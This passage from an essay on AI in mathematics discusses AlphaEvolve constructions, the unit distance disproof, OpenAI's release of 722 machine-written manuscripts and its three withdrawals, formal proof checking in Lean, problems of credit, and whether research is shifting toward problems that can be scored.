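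AlphaEvolve's sets in three dimensions led people to the better construction in Tao's paper. His theorem covers infinitely many grids, so checking AlphaEvolve's sets could not have proved it. The sets were useful as a suggestion and could have been just as useful if some had failed the check.

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom asks whether the unit distance disproof taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and his answer is "a moderated yes". He says it showed that number theory has more to offer in this kind of geometry than people had suspected. But it didn't introduce powerful new geometric tools, which he thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Sawin built on the idea quickly, posting an improved exponent the same month.

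Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a computer finding one through persistence and luck. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalize the grid and try number fields of increasing size. Gowers has a hunch that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related theorem would need many more hints.

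These cases show that people can learn from an AI's answer with further work, but not how often they do, because people are more likely to write about objects that turn out to be interesting.

### 722 manuscripts

The correctness of the Jacobian map was settled within hours, so people could study it at leisure. The correctness of OpenAI's largest release could not be settled as quickly. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

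A sign error in a witness usually makes the check fail at once. If the third coordinate of the Jacobian map ended in + x³z instead of − x³z, its value at (1, −3/2, 13/2) would be 13 instead of 0, and the two points in the original check would no longer map to the same point. A sign error in a written argument can go unnoticed until someone reads that line carefully.

The withdrawals show only that at least three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were unsound as posted. This isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day.

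The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof in mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. For those roughly 325 manuscripts, a reader can run the proof checker and then compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that this comparison matters in OpenAI's August release because a mistake in translating the theorem into formal code produces no error message and results in a true theorem about something else.

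The other 400 or so manuscripts need a reader who follows the whole argument. If each took one expert a week, reading them all once would take about eight years of full-time work. Some proofs take much longer. According to the Indian Express, Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, and Hales turned to formal verification.

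Mathematicians normally take responsibility for a paper before they publish it. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that OpenAI calls its collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers". The description is candid, but releasing the work in this form leaves much of the checking to readers. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that the company had disregarded norms that keep mathematics trustworthy.

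Someone may also need to trace where a correct proof's ideas came from, because neither a checker nor Lean can determine who deserves credit. Scientific American describes a result by OpenAI's Astra whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Wood similarly complained that the unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. A person who left out such references may not have known about them, but a language model has probably seen them in training.

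### Is research drifting towards what can be scored?

Several mathematicians worry that easy scoring will change what people work on. In a lecture at Caltech on October 9, Tao called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. Harris (2026) writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that publicity about AI milestones gives a distorted picture of the field's purposes and priorities. These are informed opinions, but they aren't measurements of a change in research.

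AI will plausibly improve fastest on tasks where a program can score the output, because both training and search work better with a good score. Companies also need results they can announce, and a solved problem is easier to report than a deeper understanding. Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems, while people usually choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply.

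The clearest evidence that the available check influences which mathematics AI works on comes from three decisions about what problems to give it, all made for good reasons. Epoch AI removed its knot problem because the checker was unreliable, although the mathematics was no less interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom left out questions that ask for an estimate or a condition, because an AI system has to be able to prove or disprove each conjecture in their benchmark. In the work on gadgets, Nagda and colleagues put considerable effort into designing proofs around objects that AlphaEvolve could search for.

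AI systems have nevertheless moved well beyond the problems that a short program can check, so the evidence from 2026 does not support a simple drift towards finite objects. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed a score for every attempt. Later results include the matrix multiplication bound, the August theorems on circuits and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude, none of which a finite object could have established. Most of the headline results still prove or disprove a precise statement, which is what the medallists were criticizing.

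It is harder to say whether human mathematicians have changed direction. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports Tao's concern that the rush is hurting young researchers, who may lose years of work when an AI system solves their problem first. That harm is serious, but it is different from a shift towards well-defined problems, and it could push people away from them. Litt thinks that AI systems working through the problem lists might even help people decide where to direct their attention and curiosity.

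A proper test of whether AI changes what mathematicians choose to study would compare the subjects of dissertations, grants and papers before and after AI became good at mathematics. It would have to separate changes in interest from changes in what people can finish, because a mathematician with an AI assistant may publish more constructions without caring any less about theory. No such comparison seems to exist yet. The most capable systems are less than a year old and a dissertation takes several years, so much of the effect would not yet be visible in the published record.
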